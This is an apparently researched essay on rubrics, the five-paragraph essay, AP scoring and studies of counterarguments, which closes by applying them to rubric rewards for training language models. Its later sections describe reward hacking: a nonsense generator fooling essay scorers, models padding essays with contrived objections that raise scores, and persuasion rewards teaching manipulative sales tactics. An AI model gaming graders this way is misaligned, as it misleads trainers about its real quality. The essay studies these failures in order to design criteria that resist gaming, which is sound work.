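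Perelman also tested the programs that Educational Testing Service (ETS) and other companies had written to score essays automatically. With Louis Sobel, Milo Beckman and Damien Jiang, he built the Babel Generator, which turns any three keywords into an essay. Labaree reports that its essays could earn a perfect score on the ETS assessment. Labaree prints an opening paragraph generated from "classroom", "pedagogy" and "inequality", which begins, "Classroom on the contradiction has not, and no doubt never will be aberrant."

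Any human grader would recognize that sentence as nonsense. Perelman's team had designed the generator around the scoring program, so their test is weak evidence of how students write. But it exposes a weakness that human graders share to some extent. Able students tend to use long words and write long essays, so these features usually accompany good writing. A grader who relies on them may score essays quite accurately until writers start adding them to raise their scores.

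### What researchers saw in classrooms

Tara Johnson, Peter Smagorinsky and colleagues (2003), in *Learning to Teach the Five-Paragraph Theme*, followed one new teacher whose state tested its students' writing. They attributed her use of the form to a combination of influences, including the test and the people she worked with. One case cannot show how often this happens, but their account fits Steve Graham's comments in Sawchuk's *Is the Five-Paragraph Essay History?* (2016). Graham, who has studied writing instruction for over thirty years, said that many teachers fall back on the form because they learned it at school and had little training in teaching writing.

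In *The Testing Trap*, George Hillocks (2002) compared the writing assessments of Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas by studying scoring guides and interviewing teachers and administrators. He found that the five-paragraph essay dominated the teaching of writing in Illinois and Texas, which used tests with set questions. In Kentucky, where students compiled portfolios of work done over a longer period, teachers taught more kinds of writing. Kentucky also held schools to account for their results, so high stakes alone don't seem to produce the five-paragraph essay. But the five states differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests.

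Linda Mabry (1999) argued in *Writing to the Rubric* that rubrics standardise writing as well as scoring, because teachers teach to the rubric and students write to it. Her criticism extends beyond the five-paragraph essay, since students who all write to the same criteria would produce similar essays even if the criteria were good.

Harry Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as Learning?*, found something similar outside the American timed essay, in British colleges and workplace training. Tutors gave learners detailed criteria, commented on their drafts and coached them until the work met the criteria. Torrance accepted that clearer criteria and more help make learners more likely to succeed, but he worried that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning.

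Royce Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading*, questioned the use of a fixed list of criteria. A marker can find that an essay does well on each criterion and is still mediocre as a whole. She may also notice a merit or a fault that the list omits. Then she has to choose between the score that the criteria produce and her own judgement of the essay. Sadler's argument is conceptual, not experimental. Suppose a rubric lists a clear thesis, a fair statement of the other side and a reply to an objection. An essay could have all three and still rest on a false history of the Great Depression.

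### The case for forms and criteria

Teachers who use the five-paragraph essay mostly defend it as a stage that students pass through. Mark Anderson, a New York teacher, told Sawchuk that you can't break the rules until you know them. At an earlier school, he had seen freer, workshop-style methods fall short for students with disabilities or weak spelling and grammar. The five-paragraph structure at least helped them state their ideas clearly. Melissa Mazzaferro, a Connecticut teacher, also starts with the classic strategies but doesn't hold students to three points. When older students brought her college application essays in five paragraphs, she made them start over.

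Gerald Graff and Cathy Birkenstein go further in their textbook *They Say, I Say* (2006). They think experienced writers rely on moves they no longer notice, such as summarising a view before answering it, and that it is unfair to keep these from beginners. The book therefore gives students templates for the moves, with blanks to fill in. The central template presents the writer's claim as a response to what somebody else has said. Another has the writer raise a sceptic's objection and answer it. Although Labaree is hostile to the five-paragraph essay, he recommends the book, and his graduate students find its templates very useful.

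A student who has to complete "a reader might object that" must find an objection, which she may not have looked for otherwise. Graff and Birkenstein warn that writers sometimes summarise a familiar cliché instead of what the author said, which is in effect a straw man. The template can't prevent this, and in the essay on meat the trivial objection would fill the blank as well as the serious one.

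Labaree distinguishes form, a means to a valued outcome, from formalism, in which the form has become the outcome. He compares formalism to the rule for dividing by a fraction. A child who has learned to invert and multiply gets the right answer, but may not know why anyone would divide by a half, or why the answer is larger than the number she started with. The arithmetic rule at least guarantees a correct result, but a template for objections does not.

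Research on teaching gives defenders of the five-paragraph essay limited support. Graham and Perin (2007), in *Writing Next*, combined experiments on students from the fourth to the twelfth grade. Explicitly teaching strategies for planning, revising and editing improved the quality of students' writing by 0.82 standard deviations on average, one of the largest effects they found. The average student who learned the strategies would write better than nearly 80% of the comparison group. But a strategy for planning isn't a fixed outline, so these experiments leave open whether the five-paragraph essay is a good form to teach. Graham told Sawchuk that surprisingly little research compares it with other ways of teaching writing.

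Rubrics also have defenders. In *A Critical Review of the Arguments Against the Use of Rubrics* (2020), Panadero and Jonsson found that many published criticisms rested on anecdote or on particular ways of using rubrics. They also objected that critics blamed rubrics in general for the faults of high-stakes testing. Their later meta-analysis with colleagues, *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and Self-Efficacy* (2023), put the average gain in academic performance from using rubrics at about 0.45 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 67th percentile.

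The gain is evidence against the claim that rubrics only do harm, but it is weaker evidence that students learned what the rubric was meant to teach. If a teacher marks work with the same rubric the students were given, those who follow it will score higher, which leaves open Torrance's question about what they have succeeded at.

### Criteria, wording and stakes

Panadero and Jonsson are right that some of the harm doesn't come from having criteria. Graders didn't penalize the invented history of the Depression because companies told them to ignore facts, and the companies could have told them otherwise. The Babel essays succeeded because the scoring program couldn't follow an argument. Hillocks's Kentucky example suggests that a different kind of test, even one with consequences for schools, narrows teaching less.

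High-stakes tests make other faults worse but don't create them. Catherine Snow of Harvard told Sawchuk that the five-paragraph form produces essays that are "comparable and gradable", and teachers want that for ordinary homework too. But under a state test, a teacher who abandons the form risks her students' scores and perhaps the school's funding.

The problem Sadler describes applies to any set of criteria. Better wording can make a list describe a good essay more accurately, but someone still has to write the list before seeing the essays. Students also seem to write to the list even when it is well worded. Torrance's learners weren't writing under time pressure for hurried strangers, and their tutors wanted them to do well, yet meeting the criteria came to stand in for the work itself. They still needed a qualification at the end, so his study doesn't show what criteria do when nothing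 depends on them. Many classroom uses of rubrics are closer to that situation, because the teacher uses the list to explain what she expects and to comment on drafts.

Rubrics also involve a trade-off between judgement and agreement among graders, which better wording can't remove. The companies Bowles describes chose visible features because graders agree about them, and a criterion that requires judgement brings disagreement back. Bowles would accept the disagreement and have local teachers assess portfolios, because they know the students and have time to read. He may be right about schools, but a large exam can't easily work that way. College Board has tried to put such a criterion into a national exam.

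### A point that a phrase shouldn't earn

Readers mark each AP English Language essay out of six: one point for the thesis, up to four for evidence and commentary, and one for "sophistication". College Board's *2025 AP English Language and Composition Scoring Guidelines Set 1* (2025) applies this scale to all three essays. Students use a set of sources to support a position in the synthesis essay, examine another writer's choices in the rhetorical analysis, and draw on their own knowledge to defend a position in the argument essay.

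The thesis point requires little more than the presence of a thesis. On a 2025 synthesis question about space debris, "The amount of space junk orbiting Earth has greatly increased in recent years" doesn't earn the point because it states an obvious fact, but a sentence that calls cost the most important factor does. The test is roughly whether anyone could deny the thesis, but readers apply it generously. Neal, the Chief Reader, counts "Gorman's claim is valid" as a defensible thesis in essays on a remark about optimism by the poet Amanda Gorman. A student can also keep the point when the rest of the essay fails to support the thesis, so an overclaim like the one in the essay on meat could lose marks only under evidence and commentary.

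Sophistication is a quality criterion, and readers may give the point for any of four things in the argument essay: consistently exploring complexities or tensions, setting out the implications or limitations of an argument in a broader context, making rhetorical choices that consistently strengthen the argument, or writing in a consistently vivid and persuasive style. Under the guidelines, an essay can't earn the point just by hinting at other arguments with openings such as "While some may argue that" or "Some people say", or by starting with a sweeping phrase like "Since the beginning of time", as White's parody does. Whatever earns the point must be "part of the student's argument, not merely a phrase or reference".

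College Board seems to have arrived at this wording by revision. *AP English Language Scoring Rubric, Free-Response Question 1-3*, apparently an earlier version, lists "engaging concession, rebuttal, and/or refutation of other arguments" among the ways to earn the point. The version that took effect in autumn 2019, *AP English Language and Composition Scoring Rubrics* (2019), instead has the line about consistently exploring complexities or tensions. Both versions include the warning about a mere phrase, but a student can do what the older line describes in one inserted paragraph, whereas the newer line requires something that runs through the whole essay.

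The change is a drawback for anyone who cares about objections in particular, because the current wording lets an essay earn the point without one if its style is vivid enough. The point therefore doesn't measure objection anticipation or any other single virtue.

Figures for the paper exam of 12 May 2021, from College Board's *AP English Language and Composition* (2021), show how differently the criteria behave.

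| Essay | Earned the thesis point | Earned all four evidence and commentary points | Earned the sophistication point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 98% | 26% | 14% |
| Rhetorical analysis | 90% | 17% | 12% |
| Argument | 97% | 14% | 6% |

Only 6% of argument essays earned the sophistication point. Nearly every student can write "some may argue", so readers were not awarding the point for that phrase alone. The thesis point did little to distinguish one argument essay from another. These rates don't show whether readers gave the sophistication point to the right essays, which would require knowing how often a second reader agreed.

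The rate has since risen to about 10% on the argument essay in each of the last two years, from 5% or 6% in the first four years of the present scoring system, according to *AP Reader Reflection* (2026), a post on the blog of the textbook publisher Perfection Learning. The post attributes part of the rise to students who vary the kind of claim they make, for example by opening with a claim of fact or value and ending with one about what people should do. The higher rate could mean that these students argue better, or that they have found a new pattern that readers like, which teachers can now teach as they once taught the three reasons.

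The same post complains that students' counterarguments were "often contrived, as if included simply as a requirement". Under College Board's wording, such paragraphs don't earn the sophistication point, but they don't lose marks either, so an anxious student still has reason to include one. *Sophistication Point*, from the test-preparation company Fiveable, gives her another reason by telling students that conceding a fair objection and then rebutting it is the skill that most reliably earns the point. The advice is reasonable, and Fiveable also stresses that the complexity has to run through the whole essay. But a student in a hurry is likely to remember only the concession and the rebuttal.

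Even the good reasons for including a counterargument tend to be about the reader's impression. The Perfection Learning post suggests five purposes to students, and the first four are winning trust, disarming opponents, making the thesis look tested and appearing fair. The last is that stating the other side's best point may lead the writer to change her position, and only this one would matter to someone writing for herself.

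Neal reports that students most often earned the point on the 2025 argument essay by exploring complexities in Gorman's claim. One wrote that campaigners for women's rights were not pure optimists, since they knew how rigid their society was and sought the vote first. This narrows the claim about optimism to something the history supports, which is much better than a stock concession. Neal recommends teaching methods that break an argument into its parts, including rebuttals, but he wants teachers to treat them as ways to help students come up with arguments, not as formulas.

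In Inside Higher Ed, one AP scorer urged colleagues to consider ignoring the sophistication point, arguing that it rewards social privilege. This complaint applies most to College Board's fourth route to the point, style, because readers may mistake the prose of their own social class for good prose. It applies less to the routes that concern an argument's tensions and limits, where a reader can at least identify the passage that earned the point.

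### From students to models

Much of this also applies to training a language model. A trainer who wants graders to agree will be drawn to visible features, as the testing companies were. A criterion that 97% of essays meet does almost nothing to show which essay is better, and a model that already writes competent prose will meet "has a thesis" nearly every time. The model will also learn to add contrived counterarguments if they sometimes raise its score and never lower it. Perelman taught his students a kind of reward hacking, and a model gets far more attempts at it than they did.

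The best arguments for the five-paragraph essay and for rubrics apply poorly to training language models. Anderson's students needed a structure because they couldn't yet organise their ideas in writing, but a current model can do that before the training starts. The gains from rubrics in classrooms come at least partly from students who read the criteria, plan with them and use them to judge their own drafts. In reinforcement learning, usually only the grader sees the criteria. A trainer could also show them to the model, but the model would still learn from the score. Training is therefore much more like a high-stakes test than a classroom where a teacher explains what she wants.

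Students also have reasons to write differently from what the exam rewards. They get bored with writing the same essay, or want to persuade someone in particular, or meet a teacher like Mazzaferro who throws out the five-paragraph essay. Most of them stop writing for the exam at eighteen. A model may have learned other habits from its earlier training, and these could restrain it for a while, but a reward for visible features would not reinforce them.

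In some respects the trainer is better off than the schools. Her grader doesn't have 600 other essays to finish and can read the philosopher an essay discusses before marking it. She can also have several graders score the same essay and look into why they disagree. And she can change the criteria at any time, which would be unfair to students but not to a model. College Board promises question types and point values that "stay consistent from year to year" so that students know what to expect, but this consistency also gives teachers and coaching companies time to work out which patterns score well. When a pattern starts to earn marks it doesn't deserve, the trainer can rewrite the criterion the next day, provided that she is reading the essays and notices.

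## Whether asking writers for objections improves their arguments

College Board tried to get better counterarguments by changing what earned a point, while psychologists have simply asked for them. In a typical experiment, students write about a disputed question, some with an extra instruction to address the other side, and researchers compare the essays. The instruction affects one essay, whereas a reward can shape a writer over thousands of scored attempts. But the instruction tells students to do what a criterion about objections would reward, and the students who don't receive it show what similar writers do without being asked.

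A writer asked for objections can mention one and move on, answer it, or revise her claim to account for it. All three responses would meet a criterion that requires only that an objection be present.

### Why writers leave out the other side

Many people ignore the case against their position when they write, a habit that psychologists call myside bias. One explanation is that they want to win. Michael Nussbaum and CarolAnne Kardash (2005) found that undergraduates wrote fewer counterarguments when told to persuade their readers. The students may have thought that including an opponent's best point would only weaken their case.

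Wolfe, in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, gives another explanation. Some writers believe that an argument is made of facts, which would give them little reason to discuss opinions they reject. In one experiment, 84 participants read a text called "More Than Just the Facts", which contradicted this belief. The text reduced myside bias in participants who were already good at arguing but increased it in those who weren't. These groups were small, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that an instruction's average effect can hide harm to weaker writers.

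### What a request changes

In another of their experiments, Nussbaum and Kardash asked some undergraduates to give reasons why others might disagree with them and to explain why those reasons were wrong. These students wrote more counterarguments and more rebuttals than students who were asked only for their opinion, because they had been told to write both. They weren't told to consider whether an objection might be right, and they could follow the instruction fully without changing their claims.

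Ferretti, MacArthur and Dowdy (2000) tested fuller instructions on younger students, including some with learning disabilities. *The Effects of an Elaborated Goal on the Persuasive Writing of Students* compared a general goal, to write a persuasive essay, with an elaborated goal that added subgoals based on the parts of an argument. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, gave this randomised trial its highest rating for design.

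Ferretti and other colleagues returned to the question in *Do Goals Affect the Structure of Students' Argumentative Writing Strategies?* Students with the elaborated goal again wrote more persuasive essays, which also responded more to other points of view. The team also analysed the structure of each argument, and differences in structure accounted for the goal's effect on quality. This suggests that the instruction worked by getting students to build fuller arguments. But the raters may also have favoured essays in which they could see the expected parts, and the analysis can't separate these explanations.

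Nearly all the students defended their position by pointing to good or bad consequences. Telling them to add parts to an argument apparently didn't lead them to look for a different kind of argument. On a question such as whether animals have rights, a student who argues only from consequences will miss much of the debate.

In *Effects of Persuasion and Discussion Goals on Writing*, Klein and Ehrhardt (2015) tested which instructions help by randomly assigning 73 students in grades 5 to 7 to one of three sets of prompts for a persuasive text about animals that are hard to classify. One group received only the goal of persuading, another also received rhetorical subgoals, which concern the moves a writer makes, and the third received subgoals about content.

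The rhetorical prompts led students to write better texts with a wider variety of moves, to write more complex statements, and to learn more about classification. The content prompts increased the number of simple statements. The experiment had about 24 students in each group, so its estimates are imprecise, but it is evidence that asking writers about form can sometimes make them think harder about the subject. For example, it is hard to answer an objection about whether a bat is a bird without working out what makes something a bird.

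Nussbaum and Schraw (2007) studied "argument-counterargument integration", the step after finding a counterargument in which a writer combines both sides into a final conclusion. Suppose a writer wants to ban factory farming and someone objects that food would cost more. She could refute the objection by showing that prices would hardly change. She could accept it and argue that the animals' suffering matters more than the extra cost. Or she could look for a solution that meets both concerns, such as a gradual ban with help for poor households.

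Nussbaum and Schraw taught some undergraduates the criteria for a good argument and gave some a graphic organiser, a sheet with separate spaces for arguments, counterarguments and a conclusion. Both aids helped students integrate the two sides, but the organiser mostly led them to refute counterarguments. This is some evidence for giving writers criteria as well as a form to fill in. Refuting a counterargument leaves the original thesis unchanged, so it is the easiest response for a writer who has already made up her mind.

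### Answered and unanswered objections

A larger body of research measures the effect of objections on readers. Experimenters write a one-sided version of a message, such as a health advertisement, that gives only the case for its conclusion, and a two-sided version that also discusses the case against. They then compare how much each one changes people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

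Daniel O'Keefe (1999) combined these experiments in a meta-analysis and separated the two-sided messages that refuted opposing arguments from those that only mentioned them. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives his results. In 42 studies, messages that refuted the other side were on average more persuasive than one-sided messages (correlation of .08). In 65 studies, messages that only mentioned the other side were less persuasive than one-sided messages (correlation of −.05).

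These effects are small. A correlation of .08 is roughly the difference between a message that persuades 54 readers in a hundred and one that persuades 46. But *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found the same order for the three kinds of message, and so did *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment that used 17 messages to check that the result didn't depend on the wording of a few.

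In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 107 comparisons between one-sided and two-sided messages, involving 20,111 participants, and found an average correlation of −0.002. This average combined messages that answered objections with messages that left them unanswered, and their opposite effects cancelled out. A grader who gives a point for "considers the other side" makes the same mistake, because she rewards unanswered objections that weaken an argument as well as answered ones that strengthen it.

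The average is also a poor guide to the effect of any single message. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect should fall in 95% of similar future studies. For two-sided messages it ran from −0.277 to 0.273, so a new experiment could easily find that discussing the other side helped or hurt a good deal. Separating messages or audiences by type seldom removed this uncertainty, as 90 of the 93 averages for a single type had prediction intervals that included both positive and negative effects.

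Persuasiveness is not a reliable measure of argumentative virtue. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 choices that writers can make in a message, and only two had an advantage that could be expected to appear again in a new study. One was giving more evidence. The other, which had the largest average effect, was "disrupt-then-reframe", a sales technique in which the seller briefly confuses the customer, for example by quoting a price in pennies, and then says it is a bargain. Rewarding a model for persuading people could teach it to use this technique.

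Philosophers often admit that they can't answer an objection to their view. This honesty leaves readers better informed, but O'Keefe's results suggest that such an admission tends to make a message slightly less persuasive. A criterion for objection anticipation should therefore allow credit for an objection that the writer leaves unanswered, provided that she says so and limits her thesis accordingly.

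These experiments are also very different from philosophy essays. They compared messages that refuted opposing arguments with messages that ignored them, which doesn't show whether the refuted arguments were strong. Refuting a weak objection may persuade the public just as well as refuting a strong one.

Christopher Wolfe, Anne Britt and Jodie Butler (2009) came closer to what a grader does, because they also asked readers to rate the quality of arguments. Readers rated the same argument higher, agreed with it more and thought better of its writer when it rebutted the other side than when it didn't mention the other side. The higher opinion of the writer is a reason for caution, since a grader who likes a writer for seeming fair may then be generous about the reasoning.

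People generally find good arguments more persuasive than bad ones, and *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes many studies in which this advantage grew when readers thought harder about the message, for instance because the topic affected them. If graders behave the same way, a grader who reads an essay quickly will be less able to tell a serious reply to an objection from a feeble one, and will go by whether there is a reply at all.

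### Teaching writers to question an argument

Many writers can't find a serious objection even when asked for one. One way to teach them is with critical questions, which are the questions to ask about a particular kind of argument. For example, if someone argues that a policy would have good consequences, a critic can ask how likely those consequences are and whether the policy would also have bad ones.

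Song and Ferretti (2013) taught some college students to revise their essays by asking and answering critical questions. Other students learned about the same kinds of argument without the questions, and a control group received no teaching. The students who learned the questions wrote better essays than both other groups, with more counterarguments and rebuttals. The difference between the first two groups suggests that knowing the form of an argument isn't enough, and that writers also need to practise looking for where it might fail.

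*Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (Nussbaum, Dove and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the skill lasts when the questions are taken away. Over time, students who worked with critical questions included more refutations related to those questions than a control group did, even in an in-class essay written without prompts. The effect didn't carry over to a course paper on whistleblowing, although these students did mention moral principles more explicitly in it.

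The failure on the course paper could mean that the students had learned to refute objections only in tasks similar to their practice. It could also mean that a longer paper on a different subject called for something else, and the moral principles are a sign that the teaching had some effect there. The main measure is also limited because it counted refutations related to the questions that the researchers had taught, which gives students who practise with those questions an advantage whether or not their arguments are better overall.

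Learning to go further and revise one's own view in response to an objection seems to take longer. In *Learning to Use Benefit-Cost Arguments*, Nussbaum and Putney (2020) followed one undergraduate as he learned to weigh benefits against costs. He also began to suggest changes that would reduce a proposal's disadvantages, and he later weighed benefits and costs on a new topic without prompting. Nussbaum and Putney think that long ethical discussions, the study of ethical theory and work with critical questions may all have contributed. A study of one student can't show which of them did, but what he learned is much closer to objection anticipation than adding a paragraph that begins "some may argue".

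Changing the purpose of a task can sometimes achieve part of what teaching would. In *Arguing to Agree*, Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015) studied students who discussed a question to reach a consensus and then wrote about it. These students tended to include claims that challenged their own position, reconcile those claims with it, and use points their partners had raised. Felton and colleagues caution against relying too much on persuasive tasks to teach argument. This fits Nussbaum and Kardash's finding that trying to persuade makes writers leave out the other side. A writer trying to reach agreement needs to know what the other person thinks, and has much less reason to pick an objection she can easily beat.

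### Counterclaims in school essays

Experiments measure what writers do when instructed, while a large collection of ordinary essays can show how often they address objections at all. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* describes PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays that American students in grades 6 to 12 wrote in response to 15 prompts. Annotators marked the parts of each essay, including counterclaims and rebuttals. The Learning Agency's *Improving Student Writing Through AI* defines a counterclaim as a claim that refutes another claim or gives a reason against the writer's position, and a rebuttal as a claim that refutes a counterclaim.

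In 2021 the organisers of a public machine-learning competition released 15,594 of these essays. Annotators had marked about 50,000 ordinary claims in them but only about 5,800 counterclaims and 4,300 rebuttals. At most 37% of the essays therefore contain a counterclaim, and the gap between counterclaims and rebuttals means that students often raised an objection without a separate reply to it. O'Keefe's research suggests that those students would have persuaded more readers, on average, by leaving the objection out.

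Each PERSUADE essay also has an overall score, and each marked part is rated effective, adequate or ineffective. A researcher could therefore compare essays with no counterclaim, a poor one and a good one. Crossley, Tian and Wan (2022) did similar work in *Argumentation Features and Essay Quality*, relating raters' scores to how often various parts of an argument appear and how far apart they are. Even a strong relation would be hard to interpret, because students who write good rebuttals probably also write better sentences and know more about the subject. Only an experiment that adds or removes the rebuttal, as Wolfe, Britt and Butler's did, can show what the rebuttal contributes.

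The ratings also depend on how raters understand the three levels. *Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring* (2026) summarises definitions in which an effective opening grabs the reader's attention and an adequate one tries to. That may work for openings, but a similar scale for rebuttals would leave raters to decide what a successful reply is, which is the hard part of judging how well a writer anticipates objections.

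### Stating an opponent's view

Charity is harder to request than a counterargument, because a writer has to understand a view before she can present it well. Britt found that high-school and college students correctly identified the main claims and reasons in an argument only 30% of the time, according to Education Week (2009). In 16% of their errors, they mistook the counterclaim for the main argument, and so attributed to the author a view the author was arguing against. Telling such students to be fair won't help, though practice in reading arguments might. In the same article, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn reports that students find it even harder to identify the other side's perspective and to find evidence that weakens its argument.

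Teachers often recommend that students put themselves in the other person's position. Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker (2019) tested a form of this advice in three preregistered experiments with 2,734 participants in all. They asked people to produce arguments for a view they opposed, which often softens people's opinions because they tend to be persuaded by their own arguments. Some participants first took the perspective of a person who held the view. They became less receptive to it than the other participants, and their opinions changed less.

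According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, the team proposed that when people imagine someone with different values, they think of arguments that appeal to that person's values instead of their own, and so find the arguments unconvincing. For example, someone who cares most about low taxes and has to argue for a ban on factory farming might point out that the public pays to clean up the pollution. If she imagines an animal-rights campaigner, she will probably write about animal rights instead, an argument she finds unconvincing. The effect was weaker when participants imagined someone who shared their values but disagreed about the issue.

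Catapano concludes, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, that arguing for the other side can move people from entrenched views, but that taking the other person's perspective can undermine this. The experiments are less discouraging about charity than they seem, because they measured how open the writers were, not how well they had presented the opposing view. The argument about animal rights is probably closer to what the campaigner thinks than the one about taxes, and a grader checking it against her own words should prefer it.

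Still, the experiments show that restating a view fairly is different from considering it fairly. A writer could state an opponent's reasons accurately and in the opponent's own terms, give them no weight in reaching her conclusion, and still get full credit under a criterion that checks only the restatement. The grader also has to check how she then deals with the view, for example whether her objection still applies to the version she has just presented.

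### What a request can and can't get

A clear thesis is the easiest of the four virtues to obtain by asking, because a writer usually knows what she thinks and can state it with little effort. O'Keefe's reviews suggest that holding back for fear of seeming pushy is a mistake. Across 17 studies, messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than messages that left it out, with a correlation of about .10. Across 18 studies, specific conclusions had a similar advantage over vague ones. Stating the conclusion helped just as much with readers who initially opposed it. But greater persuasiveness doesn't show that the writer's reasons support the conclusion, and asking for a bold thesis may well make overclaiming worse.

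Writers include counterarguments when asked, and rebuttals if the request mentions them. Finding an objection that matters and changing the conclusion in response take other skills, and the experiments that improved those skills used practice, repeated questioning or a different purpose for writing. Asking writers to describe an opponent's view fairly is enough only if they can already interpret that view correctly, and many students can't.

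Precise distinctions are the least tested of the four. These experiments counted claims, counterarguments and rebuttals, which a writer can supply one at a time. To draw a useful distinction, a writer has to notice that an argument relies on two meanings of a word. If she doesn't notice this, she can only invent a distinction when asked for one, and it will probably be hair-splitting. Critical questions may be the best way to teach this skill as well, since a writer can learn to ask of any argument whether a word means the same thing in both premises.

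## Writing the criteria and combining them into a score

When a teacher asks for an objection, students usually supply one whether or not it is any good, and a model will do the same for a reward. To get good objections, a trainer has to word the criteria so that a weak objection earns little, and combine them so that high scores on other criteria can't easily make up for it.

### From a list of criteria to a number

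Most trainers combine criteria with a weighted sum. Suppose a rubric has m criteria. For each criterion i, the grader gives the essay a score sᵢ, from 0 (not met) to 1 (fully met). The trainer has already given the criterion a weight wᵢ, which is larger for more important merits and negative for faults. The reward R is then

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / W

where W is the sum of the positive weights only. Because of the division by W, an essay that has every listed merit and no listed fault scores 1, however long the list is. If faults push R below 0, the trainer counts it as 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubrics in reinforcement learning, describes this as the standard method. The grader there answers only yes or no on each criterion, so every sᵢ is 0 or 1.

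The training method in that paper compares eight answers to the same question, so only the differences between their scores affect what the model learns. A criterion that all eight answers meet has no effect, whatever its weight.

### Rewriting "includes a counterargument"

Take the essay on meat again, which argues that killing animals for food is wrong because animals can suffer. A trainer who wants objection anticipation might start with a presence criterion:

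*The essay includes a counterargument.*

One sentence is enough to meet it: "Some may argue that people have always eaten meat, but that does not make it right." The trainer can rule this out by requiring the objection to have a target:

*The essay raises an objection and identifies the premise or step in its own argument that the objection attacks.*

The argument says nothing about tradition, so the sentence now fails. But a writer could still object that oysters probably don't suffer. This attacks the premise about suffering, yet it leaves the case against killing cows untouched. The next version therefore measures how much the target matters:

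*If the objection were right, how much of the case for the thesis would be lost? (0 to 1)*

The point about oysters now earns very little, and the objection that a farmer could kill an animal painlessly earns a lot. A writer could still state that objection so feebly that it troubles nobody, for instance by remarking that some farmers are humane. So the trainer adds:

*How far does the objection, as the essay states it, succeed against the claim it attacks? (0 to 1)*

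To do well on this, the essay has to explain that an instant death after a good life involves no suffering, so the premise about suffering doesn't condemn it. The last addition concerns the reply:

*How well does the essay deal with the objection? (0 to 1)*

These last three questions are quality criteria, so a grader will sometimes get them wrong. The choice of language model as grader affects accuracy as much as the wording of the questions does.

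### Centrality, strength and dead weight

The questions about the target and the force of an objection come from the rubric that Cooper and colleagues wrote for their dataset of 951 critiques. Each critique attacks a short text, which they call the position. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, dead weight, whether it keeps to a single issue, and overall quality.

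Centrality measures how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Suppose an author believes Z because either X or Y would establish it, and she thinks X and Y are independent and each 50% likely. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X alone lowers this to 50%, a loss of a third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. An attack on both X and Y has a centrality of 1.

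Strength measures how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. A strength of 0.5 means that a reader who was certain of those claims should now be only half as confident. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, so a critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes a quarter of the position.

Cooper and colleagues trust only the product of centrality and strength, because raters often can't tell which claim a critique is aimed at. In their example, a critic objects that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, lacks an extremely important property. It does lack the property, but the property isn't important at all. If the critic is attacking the claim that approval voting has every important property, the critique is central but weak. If she is attacking only the claim that it has this property, the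 critique succeeds completely but is barely central. One rater might give 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength, and another the reverse, but both get a product of 0.1.

Something like this happened when four raters scored a critique of approval voting, which argued that the system still forces voters to think strategically. Their strength scores ran from 0.55 to 0.94, but the products of strength and centrality ran only from about 0.21 to 0.34. Multiplying fractions narrows the range somewhat anyway, but the rater who gave 0.94 for strength gave just 0.34 for centrality, as one would expect from someone with a narrower target in mind.

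Multiplying strength by centrality also penalizes straw men. In one of the rubric's examples, the position is that an AI's ability to remember everything makes it potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that remembering everything doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes an agent that remembers a lot and does no harm. The critique has fairly high strength because it refutes the claim it attacks, but very low centrality because the position doesn't make that claim.

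Generic complaints get almost no credit. A critic who says only that the position doesn't justify its claims should usually score 0 for strength. Calling one claim unjustified without giving a reason to doubt it earns little unless the claim is obviously suspect. Reporting that most philosophers reject a view earns nothing, because it adds no argument against the view. Cooper and colleagues also give no credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know it and could accept it. If someone recommends a policy for one advantage, saying that it could have downsides is not an objection unless the critic names one.

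It can be hard to decide whether a position already takes a point into account. One position in the dataset proposes that the state relocate households until every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. A four-sentence critique replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposed such a policy would surely have heard of that right, but the proposal doesn't mention it. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, and this was one of only three disagreements that stayed large after their long meetings.

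"Dead weight" is the share of a critique that isn't argument, clarification, or relevant information. The rubric's example is "the position doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", which doesn't specify the complexities. Extra sentences of explanation don't count as dead weight, and neither do bad arguments, because they are at least attempts to argue. The criterion therefore identifies padding, which models produce a lot of, without penalizing thoroughness.

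Cooper and colleagues designed these rules to measure finished critiques, and one of them would be risky in a reward. Under that rule, a critique whose arguments are 90% wrong gets the same product that its one correct argument would get alone. This is a fair measure of how badly the critique damages the position, but a model rewarded this way could keep adding objections until one worked. The overall score partly protects against this because raters start from the product and then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding, so a perfect refutation in a muddled, error-filled text might get 0.5. A trainer could use a score like that, or let the writer choose one objection and grade only that one.

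The scale may be too fine. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, raters sometimes differed by nearly 0.3 on strength and could find no concrete reason for it. They could usually find one for the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. Replacing the scale with three or four levels, each with a description, would probably lose little information.

### A course rubric and a benchmark

Philosophy teachers write comparable criteria for students who must object to an author's argument. In one course, the objection is worth up to 25 points. For full marks, the paper must explain whether the objection questions a premise or an inference, state the objection's own premises and conclusion clearly, and show how the conclusion follows. The objection must also be valid, or at least strong enough that its premises would make its conclusion probable.

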